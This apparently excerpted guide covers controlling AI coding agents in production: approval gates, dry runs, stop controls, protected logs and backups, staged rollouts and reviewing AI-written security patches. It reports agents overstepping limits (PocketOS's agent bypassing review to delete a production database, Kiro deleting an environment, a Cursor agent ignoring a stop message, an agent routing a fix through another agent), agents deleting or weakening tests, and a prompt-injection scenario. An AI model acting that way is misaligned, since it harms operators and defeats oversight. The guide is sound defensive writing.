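The agent that proposes an action doesn't need to hold the credential. A separate program can hold it and carry out the action once a person approves, as Google's execution service does for changes its agents propose. This prevents a hijacked agent from misusing its access in the minutes after an approval. The program should be ordinary software with fixed rules, not another language model, so that a persuasive message can't change what it accepts.

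Such a program controls only the requests that go through it. Railway already let customers review a list of changes before they took effect, but PocketOS's agent bypassed that review by calling the older API directly. A team should therefore list every way to change production, including old APIs, command-line tools and the deployment pipeline, and try each one with the agent's identity.

The approval must also be something the agent can't supply. Crane argues that hosting companies should demand a confirmation that no agent can complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or confirming by text message or email. Typing the name would not have helped, since an agent that can write a deletion command containing the volume's identifier can presumably type its name too. Email would work only if the agent had no access to the mailbox.

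### Dry runs

The person who approves an action needs to know what it will do, and the agent may be wrong about that. PocketOS's agent wrote afterwards that it had believed it was deleting staging storage. If so, its request for approval would probably have described cleaning up an unused staging volume, and a busy engineer might well have approved it. A dry run by the hosting system could have shown that the volume held the production database and that its backups would be deleted too.

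Google requires every tool its agents use on production to support dry runs. This works as a control only if the program that executes the agent's actions performs the dry run, shows the reviewer the result and blocks any action that hasn't had one. If the agent can choose whether to do a dry run, it may skip it when it is confident but wrong, which is when the dry run would be most useful.

Dry runs work best for actions whose harm depends on what they touch, such as deletions, configuration changes and new permissions. They reveal much less about new code. A dry run of the O'Brien deployment would list the servers and files about to change, but it would not show that the missing filter had been protecting the customer database. The results can also go out of date, so the program should repeat the dry run just before it acts and stop if they have changed.

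To test a dry run, a team can perform one in staging and check that nothing changed, then carry out the action and compare the result with what the dry run predicted. The test should include a target that something else depends on in a way that isn't obvious, such as a seemingly spare volume that holds a database.

### Rate limits and a stop control

People approve some actions in advance, so an agent can take them without asking each time. It can still do a lot of damage by repeating one of these actions. If it wrongly restarts a server every two seconds, it will restart 600 in 20 minutes. A limit of five restarts in any ten minutes would reduce that to ten. Google also requires automated circuit breakers, which cut an agent off if it gets stuck in a loop or uses too many resources.

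A team can test a rate limit by running a script that deliberately exceeds it in staging. The team should then repeat the test with the requests split between two agents, because a limit that counts each agent separately will let a group of them do far more than intended. Rate limits would not have helped PocketOS, where one command did all the damage, so every deletion should require approval.

A stop control is for harm that is still unfolding. It also has to act on permissions, because a message telling an agent to stop is only an instruction, which the agent may not follow. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. He says a member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug. Google's Red Button avoids this problem by blocking the actions themselves.

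A team can test its stop control by having an agent run a long, harmless job in staging, triggering the stop and measuring how long changes continue. Queued jobs and any agents that the first agent started should stop too. The team should also decide in advance what happens to unfinished work, since stopping a database change halfway can leave the data worse off than finishing the change or never starting it.

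### Backups and logs

An approval gate can fail, so the company also needs backups that the agent can't destroy. They should be in a separate account, under credentials that neither the agent nor its machine can reach, and deleting them should take effect only after a delay. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has applied its 48-hour delay to every deletion made through its API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

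Backups can also fail for more ordinary reasons. In 2017, an engineer at the code-hosting company GitLab accidentally erased the production database while trying to rebuild a copy of it. According to *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* (Tokar, 2026), GitLab then found that several of its backup systems were unusable. It recovered using a six-hour-old snapshot made for staging. The only convincing test of whether a backup works is to restore it to a separate machine, count the records and time the process. The backup's age also matters, because the company loses everything entered after it was made. That meant six hours of data at GitLab, and would have meant three months at PocketOS if Railway had recovered nothing more. A separate test is to try deleting a backup with the agent's credentials.

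Logs don't prevent harmful actions, but without them nobody can tell whether an agent bypassed the approval gate. An agent that can alter its logs might edit them to hide what it did, or delete them to free up disk space. The program that executes the agent's actions should therefore write the logs, and the agent should not be able to edit or delete them. An account the agent writes afterwards, like the PocketOS confession, is not a substitute for these logs.

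Google keeps an unchangeable record of each action under the agent's own identity. Anthropic sends every tool call and every message between agents to a central security log, and Clinton says the company treats the agents as a new type of insider threat. OWASP recommends also recording who approved each code change and which AI tool and model version produced it.

Logs need their own backups. In August 2026, staff at Nottingham University Hospitals in England, working without AI, ran a script with one wrong setting and overwrote an old maternity records system. *The backup that saved the data and lost the evidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the trust restored the clinical records but not the full history of who had viewed them over 11 years. A good test of the logs is to pick a production change from last month and work out from them alone who requested it, who approved it and exactly what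 ran. The team should also try to delete an entry with the agent's credentials.

### Access through other agents

Anthropic's alert-handling agent stayed within its three permissions when it asked another agent to push a fix, a request that a human review gate caught. Posting in a channel is harmless if only people read it, but this channel reached an agent that could write code, so permission to post messages was partly permission to get code written. Permission to write documents can work the same way if other agents act on those documents.

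An agent's effective access includes the access of every agent that might act on its messages or documents, and of any further agents those can reach. A team can map this by drawing an arrow from one agent to another wherever the second might act on the first one's output. If any chain of arrows leads to an agent that can deploy to production, without requiring a person's approval along the way, the first agent can in effect deploy software, whatever its own permissions are.

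Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks the authority to take an action gets an authorized program to take it for them. OWASP recommends that agents treat each other's output as untrusted and not pass on all their own permissions when they delegate work. Cutting off contact between agents would be safer still, but it would also prevent much useful work, and Anthropic chose not to do it. Clinton reports that Anthropic's agents now routinely talk to each other on Slack, and he advises companies to keep such conversations in the same channels people use.

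The gate at Anthropic worked because it covered the action, so it didn't matter which agent made the request. This is one incident, described by the company that built the agents, and it doesn't show how often such requests happen or how many succeed elsewhere. Any company can test its own systems by having an agent with few permissions ask one with more permissions to make a harmless but forbidden change. The request should stop at the gate, and the reviewer should see which agent first asked for it. If only the second agent's name appears, the reviewer may assume that an engineer asked for the change.

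### A checklist for judging a gate

A failed attempt to bypass an approval gate shows that the gate works. Testers should make such attempts in a staging copy with the same permissions as production.

- When someone tells the agent to deploy without asking, the target system refuses.
- Nothing the agent can read contains a credential that works on production.
- The agent can't approve its own request, and no other agent can approve it either.
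- An approval covers one exact action, and it lapses if anyone changes that action or waits too long.
- Every other way to get the same result, including old APIs and requests to other agents, leads to the same gate.
- The reviewer sees a dry run from the system that will execute the action, as well as the agent's description.
- The stop control works even if the agent ignores every message.
- The agent can't edit the gate's rules, the logs or the backups.
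- Someone has recently restored a backup and checked that the data was complete.

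## Approving and staging a production deployment

Permissions can make approval mandatory for every release, but someone still has to decide which releases to approve. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why passing tests isn't enough to decide this. Tests compare a program with written requirements, under assumptions about where it will run. The requirements may leave out something people want (the requirement gap), and the assumptions may not match the real world (the model gap). In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to speed up a system that stores values and returns them on request. The agent made it six times faster and passed every correctness test by regenerating the predictable test values on demand, without storing anything. The written requirements didn't include keeping the data customers give the system.

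A person who reads the change may notice a missing requirement, such as the online shop's need to block malicious database commands. A staged rollout tests the assumptions, because the code meets real customers while most of them still use the old version. A deployment needs both, in this order:

1. Classify the change.
2. Assemble the evidence.
3. Get approval from someone who did not direct the agent.
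4. Release to a small share of users, then to larger shares.
5. Halt if a measurement crosses a limit that the team set beforehand.
6. Confirm that the release worked, or roll it back.

### Classifying the change

The class of a change determines how many people must approve it and whether it can be deployed in stages. An agent can suggest the class, but fixed rules should assign it based on which parts of the system the change modifies, because an agent that misunderstands a piece of code is likely to misjudge how much that code matters.

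Most releases contain application code that can run alongside the old version, so they can follow the ordinary procedure. Changes to shared data need more care. Sending a new version only 1 percent of the traffic doesn't limit the damage if it runs a faulty command on the customer database, because a single server can delete every customer's records. Changes to the release process itself, such as approval rules or rollback limits, also need a stricter procedure. Barnes and colleagues warn that an agent's authority over this process may grow in small steps that each look reasonable, until agents in effect control what gets released. Security fixes follow a faster route, which the next section covers.

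Configuration files should go through the same classification as code, because they can change what a program does just as much and teams often release them with fewer checks.

The class should also depend on what else is happening. Before an agent acts on Google's production systems, an automated risk check considers the time of day, open incidents and other deployments in progress. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it also considers the service's error budget, which is the amount of failure the team tolerates over a set period. The shop could release the O'Brien change on a quiet morning but should delay it on the evening of a big sale.

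### Assembling the evidence

The approver needs five pieces of evidence. The agent can write the statement of purpose, but the deployment system should produce the rest where possible, so that the agent's misunderstandings don't affect all the evidence. The entries here are invented for the O'Brien change.

| Evidence | What the request contains | What the approver should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Let customers with apostrophes in their surnames check out | Does the change do anything else? |
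| Difference from the running version | Deletes an input filter; also includes 11 other merged changes | Why did the filter exist? Who has read the other 11? |
| Test results | All tests pass, including a new one for O'Brien | Does any test try a malicious surname? |
| Dry-run output | Replaces the checkout program on 40 servers; leaves the database structure alone | Are these the right servers? |
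| Rollback plan | Send traffic back to the previous version, in under five minutes | Has anyone tried it? What would it fail to restore? |

An approver can easily misjudge how a release differs from the version running in production. A pull request compares the agent's code with the shared code, but production may be several merges behind the shared code. For example, an approver who sees only the pull request will think the release contains just three changed lines when it also contains a colleague's new payment page.

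Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose that people review designs, intentions and policies instead of every line of code. At the shop, someone would see the plan to delete the filter before the agent wrote any code, which is a good time to object. But the finished code may depart from the plan, so the approver still needs to look at the code changes and should read the risky parts closely.

### Who should approve

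Alice, the engineer who gave the agent its task, is a poor choice of approver. She wanted O'Brien to be able to check out, so she will probably try that name, see that it works and approve. Bob, who looks after the customer database, is more likely to wonder what the filter was for. A good approver knows the affected system, has time to read the evidence and can refuse without having to justify the delay to Alice's manager. It also helps if the approver is on call that night.

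Another agent can read the change first and point out problems, but it shouldn't replace Bob. Krentsel and colleagues argue that adding reviewing agents can't remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete requirements.

Established change-control rules already separate these roles. SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, calls for organisations to review proposed changes for their effect on security, explicitly approve or reject them, and keep records of the decisions. Another control calls for dividing duties so that one person doesn't hold incompatible powers. An optional enhancement requires two people to authorise selected changes.

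The shop accepts cards, so it must also follow PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. For each production change, version 4 of the standard requires a description and reason, an assessment of the security impact, approval by an authorised party, testing, and a way to return to a secure state if the change fails. Where a company relies on manual code review, someone other than the author must do it. These rules assume a human author. When an agent writes the code, it is sensible to count the person who directed the agent as the author, since otherwise Alice could approve work she requested.

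A second approver is worthwhile only if that person catches mistakes that the first one misses. In the earlier hypothetical deployment, one reviewer stopped half of the harmful releases, which left an expected loss of $2,500 per release. A second reviewer who stops half of the harmful releases that the first one missed saves $1,250 and costs perhaps $200 in time and delay. Stopping 8 percent of them would cover that cost.

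But two reviewers may each read less carefully because the other is also reading. If each then catches only 30 percent, they catch 51 percent together, assuming their mistakes are independent. That is one percentage point better than a single careful reviewer and saves only $50. If both miss the same things, they catch less than 51 percent.

When a deployment needs two approvers, they should have different expertise, such as databases and security, and each should record a verdict before seeing the other's. A second approval also protects against a stolen login or a dishonest employee. It makes the most sense for changes that the company can't release in stages or undo, and for changes to the release process itself.

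### The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS) went down after engineers let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which relays the newspaper's account, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. AWS had given its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

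Amazon gave a different account in a post on 20 February. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. According to Amazon, the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. The company said it received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

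The two accounts conflict less than the argument over blame suggests. Amazon's post doesn't address whether Kiro deleted the environment or how long the outage lasted. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which fits the report that the agent inherited an operator's permissions. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer might not have chosen to. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but that doesn't show they are equally rare.

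The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. In its post, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so the dispute may be over what counts as an AWS outage.

Amazon defended Kiro partly by saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. But the person who answers is normally the engineer using the tool, so this default doesn't provide independent approval. An engineer who has asked the agent to fix a problem may well accept its plan.

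After the outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. Amazon doesn't explain exactly what the reviewer checks. A reviewer who checked each action would probably have questioned a request to delete a live environment. If the reviewer checks only an engineer's request for access, the agent could still do anything that the access allows. Sending traffic in stages would not have helped, because deleting an environment affects all its users at once, but the separation between AWS regions did limit the damage to one region.

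Published descriptions of deployment agents suggest that most have much less freedom. In their May 2026 paper, Barnes and colleagues found that research prototypes such as Repairnator and RepairAgent write patches but let people decide whether to merge them. Commercial tools from Datadog, Nx and Gitar watch for failed pipeline runs and submit their repairs as pull requests. GitHub, GitLab, Google and Amazon Q also leave merging to people. None of the systems had a formal proof of the agent's safety, so they relied on permissions and approval rules to keep it safe.

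Amazon Q appears on that list, yet the Financial Times quoted an AWS employee as saying that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention". A product's documentation describes how the vendor intends it to be used, but customers or the vendor's own staff may set it up differently. Barnes and colleagues did not attempt a systematic review, and they note that researchers have studied how agents contribute code but not how organisations govern its release. This evidence therefore does not show how often agents deploy without approval.

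### The dispute over senior sign-off

A separate argument began in March 2026, after a run of failures at Amazon's online store. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report on an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, said that AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers would need sign-off from more senior engineers.

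On 11 March, Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than it should have.

Other leaked documents suggest that Amazon did tighten approval, but by a different rule. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* quotes Treadwell on temporary "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the store. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day reset covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers must document their changes and get two reviews before deployment. If that rule applied to all changes to those systems, with or without AI,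 the reports of stricter approval and Amazon's denial could both be accurate. This seems the most likely explanation, but it relies on documents that the public has seen only through the press.

The Financial Times also reported that a draft document for the meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting. So at least one person at Amazon suspected that these changes contributed to the outages, but the draft doesn't establish that they did.

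Requiring two reviews for critical systems is a better rule than requiring extra approval for AI-assisted changes. Where AI writes most of the code, the label "AI-assisted" applies to almost every change, and engineers can avoid the extra approval by leaving it off. It is also unclear whether the label would cover a change that an engineer makes by hand on an AI tool's advice, as happened in the wiki incident. It is easier to establish whether a system is critical. A senior reviewer helps if they know the system, but one from another team may know less about it than the junior engineer who works on it every day.

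### A rollout with numbers

Once Bob approves the release, the deployment system should send it to customers in stages. Suppose 10,000 people reach the shop's checkout every hour, and each comes only once. The new version goes to 1 percent of them for an hour, then 10 percent for two hours, then 50 percent for four hours, and then everyone.

The last column shows the number of people harmed by a fault that affects one customer in 200, for example, only those who pay with a particular gift card.

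| Share of traffic | Duration | Customers on the new version | Running total | Running total harmed by the gift-card fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 hour | 100 | 100 | 0 or 1 |
| 10% | 2 hours | 2,000 | 2,100 | About 10 |
| 50% | 4 hours | 20,000 | 22,100 | About 110 |
| 100% | First 24 hours | 240,000 | 262,100 | About 1,310 |

A fault that breaks every checkout is easy to catch. At the 1 percent stage, a customer reaches the new version every 36 seconds, so five people fail to pay in about three minutes. If the shop released to everyone at once, 500 would fail in the same time.

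The gift-card fault is harder to spot. There is a 61 percent chance that none of the first 100 customers uses a gift card. Even when some do, their failures are mixed with ordinary ones. Suppose 1 percent of checkouts also fail in the old version, mostly because people mistype their card numbers. The team then needs a failure limit that a faulty release will exceed but a healthy one usually won't.

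With only 100 customers, halting at two failures would stop about a quarter of healthy releases by chance, while halting at five would stop about one in 300. The limit can be tighter when there are more customers, because chance affects the failure rate less. At the 10 percent stage, the team might halt at 30 failures among 2,000 customers, or 1.5 percent. This would stop about 2 percent of healthy releases and catch the gift-card fault about half the time. At the 50 percent stage, a limit of 250 failures among 20,000, or 1.25 percent, would almost never stop a healthy release and almost certainly catch the fault. By then the fault would have harmed at most about 110 people, compared with 1,200 in the first day of an immediate full release.

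The team should set these limits before the rollout begins, because someone who has waited all afternoon for a release will be tempted to explain away a bad number. If a limit is crossed, ordinary software should send traffic back to the old version without waiting for a person, which makes this rollback a pre-approved action. The agent can help find out why the release failed, but it shouldn't be able to change the limits or restart the rollout without a new approval.

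The team should compare the new version with the old one over the same hours, since a problem at the card company would raise failures in both. The first 1 percent of customers should resemble the rest. If they are all shop staff, the gift-card fault may go unnoticed until outside customers start buying. The team should also track other measures besides errors, such as average order value, because a wrong price causes no failures but will change that average.

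### CrowdStrike's unstaged update

A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike shows what can happen when a change passes its check and then goes to everyone. People made the update without an AI agent. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers. According to CrowdStrike (2024), the company released a configuration update for Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and the update crashed those machines.

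The Stack reports that CrowdStrike relied on an automated program called a content validator to approve security content updates. It had no deployment strategy that tested how the updates behaved on real machines. A bug in the validator let the faulty file through. iTnews' *CrowdStrike promises more testing of security content updates* says that the company trusted the check because similar ones had succeeded four times that year.

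In a later explanation quoted by SecurityWeek, the company said the update required Falcon to compare a 21st input value, but the part of the program that read the update was built to handle only 20. The program tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. A human approver would probably have missed this too, because the update made sense on its own and the mismatch was with another piece of software.

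CrowdStrike's update affected machines that were online and received it during the 78 minutes between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* puts the total at 8.5 million Windows devices, which is Microsoft's estimate rather than a count by CrowdStrike. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 percent of those machines first and halted when they crashed, it would have affected about 85,000. That would still be a serious outage, so a sensible first stage would be much smaller and start with the company's own computers.

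Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already crashed, and people had to fix many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later. A rollback plan for software on other people's computers has to allow for computers that no longer start.

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says the company has since added deployment layers and acceptance checks for these updates, and promises customers more control over when they receive them. A security company has good reason to release updates quickly, since a new attack may already be spreading. But even a short first stage would probably have revealed this crash, because it occurred the next time Windows sent the software a certain kind of routine notification.

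### Confirming the release or rolling it back

Even if a rollout reaches 100 percent without a halt and nothing measurable goes wrong, someone should still check that the release achieved its purpose. For example, if it was meant to fix payments for customers with an apostrophe in their name, they could look for a real customer with such a name who has paid since the release. The team should keep the old version ready for a few days in case a problem takes longer to appear.

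Rolling back is easy during the early stages because most servers still run the old version. It is harder if the release has changed the database. For example, if the new version renames the column that holds surnames, the old version will look for the column's former name and fail, so rolling back would break the checkout completely. Engineers can avoid this by adding the new column beside the old one, keeping both up to date, and deleting the old one in a later release, once they have confirmed the new version works.

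Rolling back a change also removes every change released after it. The risk from this, called the Intervening Pull Request Problem, grows with the number of later changes. Suppose the shop finds a fault on Thursday in a change it released on Monday, and it has released five other changes since. If each of the five has a 2 percent chance of being something the shop can't safely lose, such as a security patch, rolling back has about a 10 percent chance of removing at least one such change. With 40 later changes, the chance is about 55 percent. Some of the later changes may also depend on the faulty one, so removing it alone may break them.

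Google's engineers suggest two ways around this. One is a feature flag, a setting that turns one piece of code on or off without changing the rest of the program. If the O'Brien change had a flag, the shop could restore the filter in seconds and keep everything released since. Turning a flag on changes what customers get, so it needs the same approval and staging as a deployment. Teams also need to remove old flags, because nobody can test every combination of dozens of them.

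The other is to fix forward, which means releasing a new change that corrects the fault. Agents can write such patches quickly, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect agents to deploy them too. Fixing forward avoids removing other people's work, but it puts new code into production just after the team has learned that its checks missed something. The patch should have its own approver and rollout. If the fault is hurting customers, turning off the feature is usually safer than waiting for the patch or rushing it.

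Smaller releases are easier to roll back, but staging limits how many a company can make. The shop's rollout takes seven hours to reach everyone, so the shop can complete only three a day if it runs them one after another. If agents produce 40 changes a day, the shop has to bundle them, which makes each release harder to check and undo.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect fixed waiting times to become a bottleneck. They call for adaptive rollouts, in which automated checks measure the health of a release and advance it as soon as the evidence is good enough. They say Google must invest in this but report no results. Adaptive rollouts should work best for very large services. At the 1 percent stage, a service with a million visitors an hour can show a new version to 100 people in 36 seconds, while the shop needs an hour, however fast its software is. The shop would do better to bundle its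 spelling corrections and colour changes into one release and to release anything that touches payments or customer data separately.

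## Reviewing security fixes

A security fix reaches customers the same way as any other release, but it is harder to approve. It works only if it blocks every attack that could use the flaw, and no single test can confirm that. Customers also remain exposed while the fix waits for approval.

Suppose a researcher tells the online shop that its order-search page builds a database query carelessly, so anyone can type database code into the surname box and see every customer's orders. An agent writes a fix within minutes, and someone has to decide whether to release it.

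### How a fix can fail

A fix may stop the reported attack but leave the flaw in place. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. When a function call has many arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong limit in the code, it sometimes didn't, and the part of mruby that runs programs then read the wrong memory and crashed. The developers corrected the limit. An AI agent instead added a check where the crash occurred, which stopped the reported crash, but similar calls could still read the wrong memory.

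A fix can also break legitimate use. In nDPI, a tool that identifies network traffic, an agent prevented a memory overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections, so the tool could no longer extract them.

Some fixes create new faults. *SoK* (2026), a study of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for automated repair systems, describes a patch that removed a call that released memory. The patched program leaked memory, which can eventually crash it.

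Even a correct fix can help attackers if they see it before users install it. *Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk* (Pik, 2026) points out that Anthropic publishes Claude Code's security fixes with descriptions of what was broken, which shows attackers what is still broken in older versions. Leaving out the description helps only a little, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. The shop can update its own website for everyone at once, so this problem mainly affects software that other people install.

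An attacker may use prompt injection, because the agent usually has to read a vulnerability report that a stranger may have written. The report could contain instructions, invisible to a human reader, to switch off a login check. The agent might fix the reported flaw correctly but also disable the check. OWASP warns that reviewers who concentrate on the requested change tend to miss edits elsewhere, and calls this the most common review failure with coding agents.

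### Why passing tests is weak evidence

The researcher's report to the shop includes one working attack, which is to search for the surname `x' OR '1'='1`. The database then looks for orders where the surname is x or where 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns every order. The agent responds by rejecting any surname that contains "or":

```python
def find_orders(surname):
    if "or" in surname.lower():
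        raise ValueError("Invalid surname")
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'")
```

The shop runs two tests. The reported attack fails, as it should, and a search for Smith still finds Smith's orders. But customers called Taylor and Morris can no longer find theirs. An attacker can also get around the check with the database's UNION keyword, which adds results from another query. A better fix removes the cause:

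```python
def find_orders(surname):
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?", [surname])
```

This version sends the surname separately from the command, so the database treats it as text whatever it contains. It passes the same two tests, so a reviewer can't use them to tell the good fix from the bad one. It also lets O'Brien search for his orders, because his apostrophe no longer breaks the query.

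The bad fix is hypothetical, but it resembles real ones. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-written patches relied on minimal input checks, and simple attacks still succeeded. Human-written patches in the experiment made more structural corrections.

A larger set of tests helps only if it covers the right code. *DeepDiff* (2026) notes that a project's existing tests may never run the code a patch changed. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give an example from the programming language PHP, whose `range()` function lists the values between two endpoints. The function crashed on some mixtures of input types. One possible patch refuses mixed inputs, which stops the crash and passes all of PHP's earlier tests. But PHP deliberately allows programmers to mix a number with a numeral written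 as text, as in `range(9.9, '0')`, so this patch would break any program that does. The developers kept the feature in their own fix and added a test for it.

### How often AI-written patches are wrong

Le and colleagues used such developer-written tests to measure how many AI patches only look correct. They collected 112 past security-relevant bugs from 84 open-source projects and had an agent fix each one. Then they checked whether the patched program still built, whether the known exploit still crashed it, and whether it passed both the project's earlier tests and a test, not shown to the agent, that the developers had written alongside their own fix.

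Shen and colleagues built a harder set of 213 tasks, using flaws whose cause lies away from the place where the program crashes. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches had closely matched the developers' published ones, so they moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code. To check a patch, they generated further attacks on the same flaw, compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired copy, and ran the project's own tests.

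| Study | Agent and model | Stopped the known exploit | Passed the stricter checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Shen and colleagues | Average of 11 agents | 83.1% | 45.3% |

In the AI Cyber Challenge study, people reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check and found that 20 of 53 from Claude Code were wrong, as were 26 of 57 from a second agent. Some of the contest's purpose-built systems did better. About 84 percent of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, as were all of Shellphish's. Shellphish may have done better because it tested each patched program with random inputs for five minutes before submitting the patch, but the study also suggests that its result reflects which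 flaws it happened to patch.

Across the three studies, roughly a third to a half of the patches that passed the usual checks failed a stricter one. These figures may overstate how often AI-written security fixes are dangerous. Shen and colleagues chose difficult flaws, and both their study and the AI Cyber Challenge rely heavily on low-level code, where memory errors are common. A developer's test can also reject a safe patch because it handles an unusual input differently. But strict checks can miss faulty patches too. Shen and colleagues read the patches that had passed all their checks and found that about 7 percent of those written by Codex still left part of the flaw's cause in place.

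Better models have only slightly narrowed the gap between the share of patches that stop the exploit and the share that pass the developers' tests. In Le and colleagues' study, the first share rose by 12.5 percentage points between Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7 and the second rose by 17, which still left them almost 30 points apart. Spending more didn't help much either. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, the share of tasks Codex solved rose from 59.2 to 61.5 percent.

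The usual check on a security patch is whether it stops the exploit, but this can be less informative if the agent has seen the exploit. With Sonnet 4.0 and bugs in the Go language, showing the agent the exploit raised the share of patches that stopped it from 69 to 95 percent, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 42 to 48 percent. A reviewer should therefore withhold some attacks from the agent and use them to test the patch.

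### A procedure for reviewing a fix

The agent can prepare most of the evidence, but a separate system should run the tests, and a person should judge the results.

1. **Reproduce the flaw.** Run the attack on an unpatched copy of the system in staging. If it doesn't work there, its failure on the patched copy proves nothing. Some flaws depend on timing, so Le and colleagues ran each exploit ten times.

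2. **Confirm that the fix removes the cause.** The reviewer should be able to explain how the attacker's input leads to harm and where the patch breaks that chain. A check added at the exact point of the crash is a warning sign. In 92 older tasks where the developers had fixed the flaw elsewhere, 64 percent of Codex's patches still changed a function listed in the crash report. The reviewer should then try variations on the attack. Software can generate these by altering the original input, a method called fuzzing. Ten minutes of fuzzing aimed at the flaw gave Shen and colleagues a median of 33 new attacks, compared with 4 from ten minutes of ordinary fuzzing.

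3. **Run regression tests.** These check that existing features still work. It also helps to send the same ordinary inputs to the old and new versions and compare the results. At the shop, replaying a day's searches would quickly reveal the problem with Taylor. Some differences will be intentional, so a person has to look at them. Shen and colleagues found 18 Codex patches that passed every check except the comparison of outputs, and all 18 were wrong. The reviewer should also look for deleted or weakened tests, since OWASP warns that agents sometimes get a passing result that way.

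4. **Look for sibling flaws.** A programmer who wrote one careless query probably wrote others. In the AI Cyber Challenge, one program contained the same memory error in five places, and some systems recognised the pattern and fixed all five together. An agent can list every similar query at the shop, though the reviewer should run a separate search too.

5. **Have an owner of the code approve it.** The PHP example shows why this matters, because only someone who knows what `range()` should accept would object to the stricter version. The approver shouldn't be the person who directed the agent. They should open every changed file, including those with no apparent connection to the flaw.

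6. **Release in stages and confirm that the fix is live.** Because a staged rollout can't show that the flaw is gone, the team should repeat a harmless version of the attack on production after the last stage and keep the ticket open until it fails.

For software that customers install themselves, the team should do as much of the review as possible in private. It can then publish the fix and the installable update together and wait before giving details that would help an attacker.

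### Where current tools ask for approval

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers and concluded that researchers have built security agents that can act, but not yet agents whose authority is clearly limited or whose behaviour others can audit. The main commercial tools leave decisions about fixes to a person.

Google's CodeMender began as a research project. In *Introducing CodeMender*, Popa and Flynn (2025) reported that it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months and that human researchers reviewed every patch before submission. Google has since offered the tool to customers. According to *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026), CodeMender proves that a flaw exists by producing a working exploit in an isolated environment, then writes and tests a patch. A language model also checks whether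 the patch disrupts existing features. Developers must approve the patch before anyone commits it to the project's code repository.

OpenAI says Codex Security tries to reproduce each flaw and proposes a patch, but doesn't change the customer's code by itself. OpenAI recommends a further AI review of the pull request to catch regressions. Anthropic's Claude Security puts each patch on a separate branch, or working copy of the code, for a person to inspect, and Anthropic promises that "Nothing ships without your approval."

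Atlassian, which makes workplace software, has described an internal pipeline for updating vulnerable libraries and system images. One program selects and groups the tickets. An agent then makes the update, runs the full build and tests, and opens a pull request. If a test fails or the update doesn't fit a known pattern, the agent stops and reports why. Engineers decide whether to merge the change. After deployment, another program checks that the live version contains the fix before updating the ticket.

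| Tool | What it prepares | What waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| CodeMender | A working exploit and a tested patch | Committing the patch |
| Codex Security | A finding, reproduced where possible, and a proposed patch | Turning the proposal into a pull request |
| Claude Security | A validated finding and a patch on its own branch | Shipping the change |
| Atlassian's pipeline | A tested pull request | Merging it |

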